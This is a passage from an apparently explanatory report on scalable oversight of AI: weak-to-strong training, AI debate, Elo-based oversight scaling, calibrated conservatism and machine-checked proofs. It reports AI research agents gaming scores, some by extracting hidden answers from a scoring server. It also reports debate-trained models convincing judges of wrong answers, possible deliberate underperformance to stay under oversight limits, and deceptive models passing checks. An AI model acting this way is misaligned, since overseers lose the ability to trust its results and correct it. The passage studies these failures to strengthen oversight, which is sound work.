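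Recchia and colleagues then ran two new studies with a version of GPT-4, telling participants that it was usually but not always right. The oversight methods they tested had no overall advantage. In one study, reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but in the other, online research made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

### A weak model in place of the overseer

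Experiments with people are slow, and the experts must be better than the model, which gets harder to arrange every year. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with a weaker model. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistaken ones. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave the "strong ceiling", or the best result they could expect from it.

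If the student does better than its supervisor, that is weak-to-strong generalization. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, or 100%. In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which correctly named the object in 56.6% of photographs. A stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The PGR was therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%.

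A second student reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was 58%, higher than the more accurate student's, because its ceiling was just 63.7%. PGR is the share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's ceiling that the student recovers, so a developer can get a high PGR by choosing a student with little room to improve. An auditor should ask for the supervisor's accuracy, the student's accuracy with the supervisor's labels, and the student's ceiling.

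On 22 sets of language tasks, such as judging ethical claims or the mood of a tweet, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student, but almost none with the weakest supervisors, and larger students recovered less than smaller ones from the same supervisor. The results were worst for reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap there, which is worrying because companies use reward models to train chatbots to behave as people want.

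The most effective improvement on the language tasks was an "auxiliary confidence loss". Normally the student learns to match the supervisor's label. With this change, it learns to match a mixture:

target = (1 − *α*) × supervisor's label + *α* × student's own answer

The training software rounds the student's answer to 1 (true) or 0 (false), and *α*, the weight on that answer, rises to as much as 0.75. If the supervisor assigns a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student's answer rounds to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Because it gives the supervisor's labels less weight, it helps only where the student's answers are usually better, and it made results slightly worse for smaller students.

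### Copied errors and borrowed knowledge

A student that matched all its supervisor's labels would copy every mistake and have a PGR of zero. In these experiments, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a future model may predict human mistakes much better than these students predicted the mistakes of a small model.

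One experiment tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to each question, which made copying trivial. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

The kind of mistake overseers make matters as much as the number. If a claims handler mislabels one claim in five at random, her errors have no pattern for the student model to learn, and with enough examples it can still work out the right rule. If she makes the same number of errors by approving every claim longer than ten pages, the model may learn to approve long claims. Burns and colleagues tested sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of error, and the results varied widely. An auditor who knows only that the overseers are 80% accurate can't predict what a model will learn from them.

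Their other main caveat is that the students' earlier training may have included the tested skills. The large models were trained on much of the internet, probably including science questions like the ones in the test, so the supervisor may only have had to draw out skills they already had. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this, since its students had no earlier training on labels for the photographs. But a superhuman skill might not appear anywhere in human writing, which could make it harder to draw out with weak labels.

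PGR also doesn't account for how well the student would do without a supervisor. On chess puzzles, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model before fine-tuning. A positive PGR therefore means that the student beat its supervisor, but not necessarily that the supervision helped. The auditor's file should also include the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

### When the gain occurs

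Later theoretical work explains part of the gain as averaging. A supervisor with little training data picks up accidental patterns. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) argues that a student inherits these patterns where it represents the problem as the supervisor does. Where the two differ, the patterns look like noise to the student, and enough examples average them out. A student too similar to its supervisor therefore gains little. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the supervisor must be fairly accurate and that its confidence must match how often it is right. Too much training on the supervisor's labels makes the student learn its errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) summarises work on two-layer networks, which likewise found that stopping training early is essential when the student is much larger than the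 supervisor.

Systematic errors are harder to remove. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, compared the share of unusual pictures, such as cows in deserts, in the supervisor's training data with the share in the pictures the supervisor labels for the student. The student always beats its supervisor given enough labels if the shares are equal, but may not even with unlimited labels if they differ. Its gain over the supervisor tends to shrink as the difference grows.

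These results are about a simplified mathematical model, though experiments on real images support them. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped considerably when the difference was large. If a hospital's experts labelled scans mostly from one brand of scanner, and the student learns from scans of another, the hospital shouldn't expect more labels to solve the problem. An auditor can check for this mismatch by comparing the two sets of scans, but only on features that somebody has recorded.

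### AI agents that look for better methods

By 2026, AI agents were doing this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model with a weak model's labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR on a test of chatbot replies was 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days for about $18,000.

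The result carried over only partly to other tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on computer code. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but reduced performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the improvement was half a point, which could easily be noise. They tested only one method on that model, and think a better way of drawing out the model's own judgement might have worked.

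The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one ignored the supervisor and picked the most common answer to each question, which was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted the hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the PGR rose. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. However, some methods that exploited patterns in the data had also passed tests on questions of a different kind or difficulty, and researchers normally rely on such tests to expose shortcuts.

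Wen and colleagues had allowed unlimited submissions, and found that a limit stopped the tricks only when it was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. They recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets. An auditor should also keep the answers to those datasets from the developer, because a developer can train against any score it can check repeatedly, whether people or agents do the training.

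A follow-up from August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The comparison favoured the agents, since each researcher had at most eight hours and one attempt. Still, AI agents are good at improving a defined score, so defining the score well now matters more than producing more ideas.

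### What a high score says about oversight

If a developer offers a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 97% as evidence of human control, an auditor can accept it only as evidence that a training method brought out most of a model's ability despite poor labels, on a task with known correct answers. The supervisor's role in these experiments is to label examples before training. Nobody checks the trained student's work for faults, rejects an output or tries to shut the student down.

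A high PGR can even make human review less useful, because overrides do more harm as a system improves. If a supervisor who is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions trains a model that is right on 80%, then overrides every answer she disagrees with, accuracy falls to 60%.

The score also depends on Burns and colleagues' assumption that the model they start from is not already deceiving its trainers. A model that behaved well only where people could check its answers might get an excellent PGR, and the auditor would learn nothing about its behaviour elsewhere.

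### From tasks with answers to tasks without

The purpose of all this research is to supervise work that nobody can mark, so the score matters mostly for what it implies about such work. On yes-or-no questions, the difficulty is easy to state. Whenever the student and the supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right, so

student's accuracy = *w* + *d*(2*q* − 1)

where *w* is the supervisor's accuracy, *d* is how often they disagree and *q* is the share of disagreements in which the student is right. An auditor can measure *d* without an answer key, but not *q*. If *w* is 60% and *d* is 30%, the student's accuracy could be anything from 30% to 90%. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that under certain assumptions, the student beats the supervisor by at least the amount of their disagreement. That would be extremely useful to an auditor, but the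 disagreement doesn't reveal whether the assumptions hold. Burns and colleagues list estimating a student's errors without labels as an open question.

People often generalise from tested cases to untested ones. For example, regulators approve a drug after a trial on a few thousand patients, and doctors then prescribe it to millions. If a training method worked on fifty very different tasks, and kept working as the skill gap grew, that should count as some evidence that it would work on another task.

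But doctors can see whether later patients recover, and so correct a mistaken approval. Tasks with answer keys are also not a random sample of all tasks, because they have keys only where human judgement, a calculation or a later event settles the answer. Tasks that nobody can mark are more likely to be ones on which people make shared, systematic errors, which student models tend to copy. The method may therefore work worst on the tasks where nobody can measure its performance.

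The agents' second-best method shows how the inference can fail. It achieved a good result on chatbot replies and 75% on mathematics, but did harm on code. If nobody had been able to mark the code task, an auditor might reasonably have expected a gain there too. Burns and colleagues found a similar problem in chess. After training on easy puzzles with correct answers, their models did well on the test as a whole but no better than before training on the hardest puzzles. Large models did often generalise from easy to hard language tasks, but an auditor can't tell in advance whether the next task will be one where the inference holds.

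In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute reach a similar conclusion about using AI to automate safety research. They consider training a model on a task that people can mark, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will do well at one they can't, such as designing a test that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the training may not work, however well the model predicts their results. To justify relying on this training, researchers would need either a theory good enough to predict how models generalise or a better way to judge the harder task directly, and neither exists yet. Mistakes in safety research can also be unusually harmful, because a company might release a dangerous model before anybody discovers that the assessment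 was wrong.

For now, an auditor could state that a method recovered between 47% and 97% of the gap on three named kinds of task with two named models, and decline to give an opinion on anything else.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for tasks that nobody can mark. One is work that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, as in sandwiching. The other is research that people completed after the model's training data ends, so the answer exists but the model hasn't seen it. An auditor could adapt the second idea by having overseers and their model commit to answers about experiments still in progress, then marking those answers when the results come in. Nobody would know the right answers during the test, so the overseers would be in much the same position as with a superhuman system. The test would not cover questions that never get an answer.

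## Debate and other oversight games

Having two AI systems argue over the shopkeeper's letter to Osaka would be an example of debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. A typical debate has four steps:

1. Two copies of a model take opposite answers to the same question.
2. Over a few rounds, each copy argues for its answer and attacks the other's.
3. A judge who knows less than the debaters, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
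4. If the developer uses debate for training, the winner gets a reward, so the model learns to argue in whatever way wins.

Suppose the insurer's system refuses to pay for a flooded kitchen. One copy of the system argues that the policy covers the damage, and another argues that it doesn't. The claims handler hasn't read the 90-page policy. If the copy defending the refusal misquotes an exclusion, its opponent can point to the real wording on page 41, and the handler has to check only that paragraph. The theory is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, because the liar has to keep a false story consistent while the opponent needs to find only one flaw.

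But exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. A debater can build an argument so tangled that nobody can find the flaw. Training makes the judge's weaknesses matter more. If judges tend to favour longer speeches, the model will learn to make long speeches, whether or not they are true.

### Hiding the text from the judge

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known success for debate. Judges answered questions about stories from the QuALITY reading test, but only the debaters could see the stories. AI judges were right 76% of the time with a debate to read and 48% without one, while human judges were right 88% and 60% of the time. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but when a single AI argued for one answer, a stronger AI made them less accurate.

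These judges lacked information, which is different from lacking skill. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage weakens when the judge can see the story, so some of it probably came from the debaters finding the relevant passages. That would still help a handler with no time to read 90 pages, but not the chess spectator, who can already see every piece.

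Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker AI models as judges. They compared debate with direct question-answering, where the judge answers alone, and with consultancy, where one AI argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend an answer assigned at random. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge to draw on, debate didn't consistently beat judges who answered alone.

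Consultancy is easy to beat when the AI is randomly assigned an answer to defend, because a judge who always trusts it will be right only half the time. Real systems argue for the answer they consider best, which is usually correct. When Kenton and colleagues let the AI choose its side, debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. Judges did better with debate when the AI was wrong, and worse when it was right. Judges who had only become more suspicious would produce the same pattern, so an auditor should ask how often judges rejected wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones, as well as for the overall accuracy and the baseline used for comparison.

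Accuracy may also be the wrong measure if the purpose is training. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how much better a model scores by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge. A developer can use this difference to see what the model has an incentive to learn, but an auditor of an insurer's decisions still needs to know how many were wrong.

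### Human judges since 2025

People usually have an opinion on a question before they judge it. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged debates over factual claims about it and were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges that imitated such people were right 78.5% of the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among participants who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who dealt with a single AI defending an assigned answer.

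The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group happened to start low and finished only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply about 92 judges in that group and 80 in the other, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the difference between their final scores. But another group's accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after it read the same kind of debate, before any discussion, which makes a real effect more likely. The discussion did not raise accuracy further. Counting votes worked better, with groups reaching 65% when confident judges' votes counted for more.

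Judges' confidence also helped predict their accuracy. When judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements met that threshold. An insurer could accept those judgements and send the rest to a specialist, if it can find one who outperforms the system.

Judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people named the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding or jargon. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulative side. The experiment included only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI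 judge, so an ordinary debate may be less misleading. However, training a model to win debates would also select for manipulations that sway judges.

The judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story, so some of this difference may come from the stories. An auditor could separate the effect of speaking order from that of the stories by running each debate in both orders and giving the two versions to different judges.

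All these judges began without knowing which answer the AI preferred. Recchia and colleagues tested the more usual situation, in which the overseer has already seen the AI's answer. They were concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. In one study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to difficult questions about law, surgery and an invented language, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the freelancers were right 73% to 74% of the time. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers also got 73% right.

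The research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, even with a bonus of $15 per correct answer. They may have found support for one of GPT-4's minor claims and taken that as support for its conclusion. In the other study, 192 people questioned an AI that was right 75% of the time, and their final answers were right 71% of the time.

These were models from 2023, and a newer one would make fewer errors for people to find. But the bias doesn't depend on the model's age. Recchia and colleagues point out that an overseer who hasn't seen the answer may still be biased if she can guess it. For example, someone checking whether an AI system is honest already knows that it will say it is. As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method of scalable oversight helped human judges more than hearing a modern frontier model defend its own preferred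 answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment wasn't such a test, because its consultant defended assigned answers.

### Debates with an AI judge

People can't judge millions of debates, so companies would need AI judges for most of them. The evidence on AI judges is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

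Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation. In their study, a stronger model solved coding and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker judge that could see the whole problem decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was the stronger model defending its own answer, which is a harder test than random consultancy. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

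They suggest testing both conditions before deployment, which an auditor could do without waiting for further research. But five pairings are a small basis for a rule, and measuring whether the critic beats the judge requires an answer key. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so skipping further rounds of argument would save money.

Training is a harder test, because the model has many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. With no critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong solutions, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared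 with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrain them. On a task with no answer key, a critic that wins slightly too often would be much harder to notice than one that wins nearly every time.

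### Elo ratings and chains of overseers

Most of these experiments compare methods at one or a few skill gaps. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent who tries to get past it, and rated both with the Elo system from chess. A player's chance of winning is

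1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal players each have a 50% chance. A player who is 200 points ahead wins 76% of the time, one who is 400 ahead wins 91%, and one who is 400 behind wins 9%.

Being better in general doesn't make a model equally better at every game, so Engels and colleagues kept two kinds of rating. For general skill they used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. For each game, they rated every model separately as overseer and as opponent. They then fitted a line with up to three parts. It is flat while a model is too weak to play at all, rises as general skill starts to pay off, and goes flat again once nobody can play any better, as in noughts and crosses. On the rising part,

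game rating = starting rating + slope × (general rating − threshold)

With a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 100 points of general skill gains 50 in the game.

A weak overseer might do better by working through intermediaries. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For example, a game might give the overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general skill, with a slope of 1 for both. If the final system is 800 points ahead of the first overseer, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 400 points succeed 50% of the time each, or 25% together, and four steps of 200 points reach 33%, which is the best possible. Without the built-in advantage, extra steps lower the chance of success.

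The multiplication assumes that the steps fail independently, which is optimistic if each model picks up blind spots from the one that checked it. People would directly oversee only the first model in the chain. An auditor would need evidence for every link, and a law would need to state whether such a chain counts as human control.

For each game, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success with the best number of steps, when the final system is 400 general points ahead of the first overseer:

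| Game | The overseer's aim | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret saboteur in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the safest, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%, while random play almost never wins the other games. All four figures are extrapolations, since the models tested spanned only 274 points.

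The trends behind the figures also differ. In Debate and Wargames, general skill made models better overseers but hardly helped them as opponents. In Mafia, it helped them in both roles, but more as overseers. In Backdoor Code, it helped them more as opponents. Recchia and colleagues doubt the encouraging trend in Debate because the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

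### A maximum permitted gap

A regulator might be able to use such curves to set a maximum skill gap. It would choose an acceptable chance of successful oversight, read the matching gap off the curve, and forbid companies from deploying any system further ahead of its overseers. This would cap capability, but the cap would rise as the overseers improved.

The formula alone implies a strict limit. An overseer must be about 512 points ahead in the game to win 95% of the time, and about 798 points ahead to win 99% of the time. A regulator could therefore permit the system to be ahead in general skill only where the task strongly favours the overseer. If the task gave her a 600-point advantage, with a slope of 1 on both sides, the permitted gap in general skill would be about 88 points at the 95% standard. Even that standard may be too low, because if each new generation of models brought a 5%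 chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control after 14 generations would be below half.

The advantage also varies by task, so no single number applies to all of them. In Backdoor Code, opponents gain more from general skill than overseers do, so the same gap could be safe for this year's models but unsafe for next year's. Debate varied across four sets of questions, and on one of them general skill made little difference to either side.

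The choice of rating is also a problem. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect how pleasant people find a reply, which has little to do with hiding flaws in code, and the claims handler has no Arena rating. An auditor could rate her by having her play the game against AI models, but that would amount to a test with planted errors, and the test result would be more useful than the rating derived from it.

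Ratings also measure skill accurately only if every player is trying to win. Engels and colleagues left one model out of Wargames because it often refused to play. A model might also hold back deliberately, or because its developer had trained it to avoid anything resembling deception. If a system won only 10% of its games against an overseer when it could have won 50%, it would look about 380 points weaker than it was. A legal limit would reward this underperformance, since a developer could deploy a system sooner if it scored badly as an opponent. An auditor could therefore treat a gap above the limit as good evidence of a problem, but a gap below it as only weak reassurance.

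The curves would work better as a trigger for new tests. If an insurer tested its handlers against a system 100 points ahead of them and its new system is 250 points ahead, the insurer should have to repeat the test before deployment. The rating then only has to show that something has changed, which is much easier than predicting how often oversight will succeed.

### A guarantee about the average

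Another approach is to leave the skill gap alone and control how often the system does harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a method with a mathematical guarantee. At each decision, an AI agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing or passing the case to a person. Several weaker overseers score the same actions, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between their scores for it and for the fallback. The software then picks the action with the highest value of

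usefulness − *λ* × penalty

The number *λ* sets the level of caution. After each action, the software updates it:

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (loss − *α*)

The loss is between 0 (no harm) and 1, *α* is the average loss the company will tolerate, and *η* controls the size of the adjustment. The system becomes more cautious after harm and gradually less cautious after harmless actions.

Overman and Bayati prove that after *T* decisions, the average loss is at most

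*α* + [(*λ*\* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1] / *T*

where *λ*₀ is the starting level of caution and *λ*\* is the level at which the system always chooses the fallback. Suppose *α* is 5%, *λ*₀ is 0, *η* is 0.1 and *λ*\* is 2. The limit is 26% after 100 decisions, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000. It holds whatever situations the system meets, even if an adversary chooses them.

One test of the method used 300 real software problems. The agent's most thorough solution contained a deliberate security flaw about half the time. The overseers were ten runs of a weaker model that saw only a few of the project's files. Without oversight, 55% of the chosen solutions contained the flaw. With oversight and a target of 5%, 5.0% did. But the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, close to the 12.0% that always choosing the fallback would have solved, so most of the safety came from giving up most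 of the stronger agent's work.

An auditor would have to check whether the proof's assumptions hold where the company uses the method:

- **The fallback does no harm.** This is reasonable for a code change that can wait. A hospital may harm a patient by doing nothing, and an insurer that passes a claim to a person may get a wrong decision from her.
- **Somebody observes the losses.** In the experiment, the researchers knew which solutions contained flaws. If reviewers noticed only 44% of harmful actions, as the experts did with planted errors in the teaching videos, the software could hold the *observed* rate at 5% while the true rate was about 11%.
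- **The overseers' scores tell other actions apart from the fallback.** If they score a harmful action almost the same as the fallback, *λ*\* becomes very large. If it were 200 instead of 2 in the example above, the limit after 10,000 decisions would be 25%.

Overman and Bayati extend the proof to noisy observations, but the version that keeps the long-run target requires the errors to average out to zero. Missed harm doesn't average out, because it always makes the system look safer than it is. Another extension covers losses discovered late. A bank that decides 10,000 loans a year and learns of defaults up to three years later could use it, but the delay alone would add 30 percentage points to the limit after ten years.

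The skill gap also matters here because it affects the second and third assumptions. If overseers can't recognise harm in advance, the guarantee is slow to take effect, and if nobody recognises the harm afterwards either, the guarantee applies to the wrong number.

The software must also be able to impose its choice on the agent. *The Oversight Game* (2025), also by Overman and Bayati, drops this requirement and lets a person override the agent only if the agent chooses to ask. Under certain conditions on both sides' incentives, they prove that if the agent benefits from acting alone more often, the person isn't harmed. To rely on this result, an auditor would have to verify the agent's incentives, which is much harder than checking that software blocks an action.

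Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average. One catastrophe in 10,000 decisions is a rate of 0.01%, far below a 5% target, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to very rare disasters. The updating rule adds to the problem because, with the settings of the software experiment and a 5% target, 19 harmless solutions cancel the extra caution from one harmful one. After a long enough run of good behaviour, *λ* falls to zero, and the system will take its next action however strongly the overseers object. An auditor could accept the method for frequent, minor errors such as small overpayments, but should require a separate control, such as a fixed veto, for any action that could do serious harm the first time.

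## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this keeps the number of primes up to any given size as close as possible to its expected value.

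The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and came without a paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 24 years. Yet the communities that maintain Lean and its library certified the proof as correct the next day, without an answer key and without needing to match the system's skill.

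### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In Lean, the author states a theorem and supplies a proof. A program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. Authors can cite results from Mathlib, a public library of nearly 300,000 theorems that Lean has already checked.

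Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only component anyone has to trust. Everything else, including code written by an AI model, is "untrusted search". Checking a proof this way is like checking a finished sudoku, where a child can check the rows, columns and boxes without knowing how the solver filled them in or whether the solver was honest.

The experts who judged teaching videos caught large planted errors more often than small ones. The kernel doesn't have this weakness, because any step that breaks the rules fails the check, however subtle the mistake. It also checks line 16 million as reliably as line 1, since it doesn't tire.

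AI has made this kind of evidence much faster to produce. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long. Hales reports that in 2026 Anthropic's project on Fermat's Last Theorem generated 13 million lines in 11 days.

### Who ran the checks

The certificate of 21 November is the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted that file.

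Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks on the university's computers. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof, and Rubinstein checked that too. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports these results:

| | Original proof | Shortened proof |
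|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | about 17 million | about 76,000 |
| Modules (files of code) | 175,187 | 794 |
| Unproved assumptions | Lean's three standard axioms | Lean's three standard axioms |
| Kernels that accepted it | 2 | 6 |
| Checks finished | 21 November | 26 November |

Both versions prove the same five theorems, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a wider family of functions.

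Rubinstein ran the first check with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the developer's AI helped check the developer's proof. An auditor would normally object to that, but it matters little here because the result came from the kernels, the scripts are public, and others, including Andrew Sutherland at MIT, ran their own checks.

Repeating a check can require a large computer, however. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recounts running out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But an auditor should use a machine that the audited company doesn't control, since a company could in principle make its own machine report a success.

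### What people still had to check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. This gap is known as the specification problem. Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The real theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* if *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The faulty version leaves out "positive", and Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample.

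That mistake is fairly harmless, because the faulty statement is false and so nobody can prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the insurer wants proof that its software never pays more than a policy's limit, and an engineer submits this line of Lean:

```
theorem no_overpayment (limit payout : ℕ) : limit - payout ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The statement comes before the ":=" and the proof after it. In ordinary arithmetic, the statement would mean that the limit minus the payout is never negative, so no payout exceeds its limit. But ℕ, the whole numbers from 0 upwards, has no negative numbers, so Lean defines 5 − 8 as 0. The statement is therefore true of any two numbers, including a limit of £5,000 and a payout of £8,000. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the software could still overpay every customer. The theorem is not about the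 software at all. A useful theorem would be that, for every claim the software approves, the payout is at most the limit.

Experts had vetted a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that added this statement and the zeta function to the library. After the release, the community put the statement in a separate file, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. An auditor should likewise want people independent of the developer to settle how a claim is stated before anyone tries to prove it.

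Other statements are much harder to vet. On Xena, Buzzard describes a proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra. The definitions needed to state it fill about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a client who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

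People also had to check which axioms the proof used. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and an author can add new ones, so anybody could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, and for this proof it listed only the three standard ones. In an online discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) argued that each additional axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The figure is a rule of thumb, but an auditor should still ask for the list.

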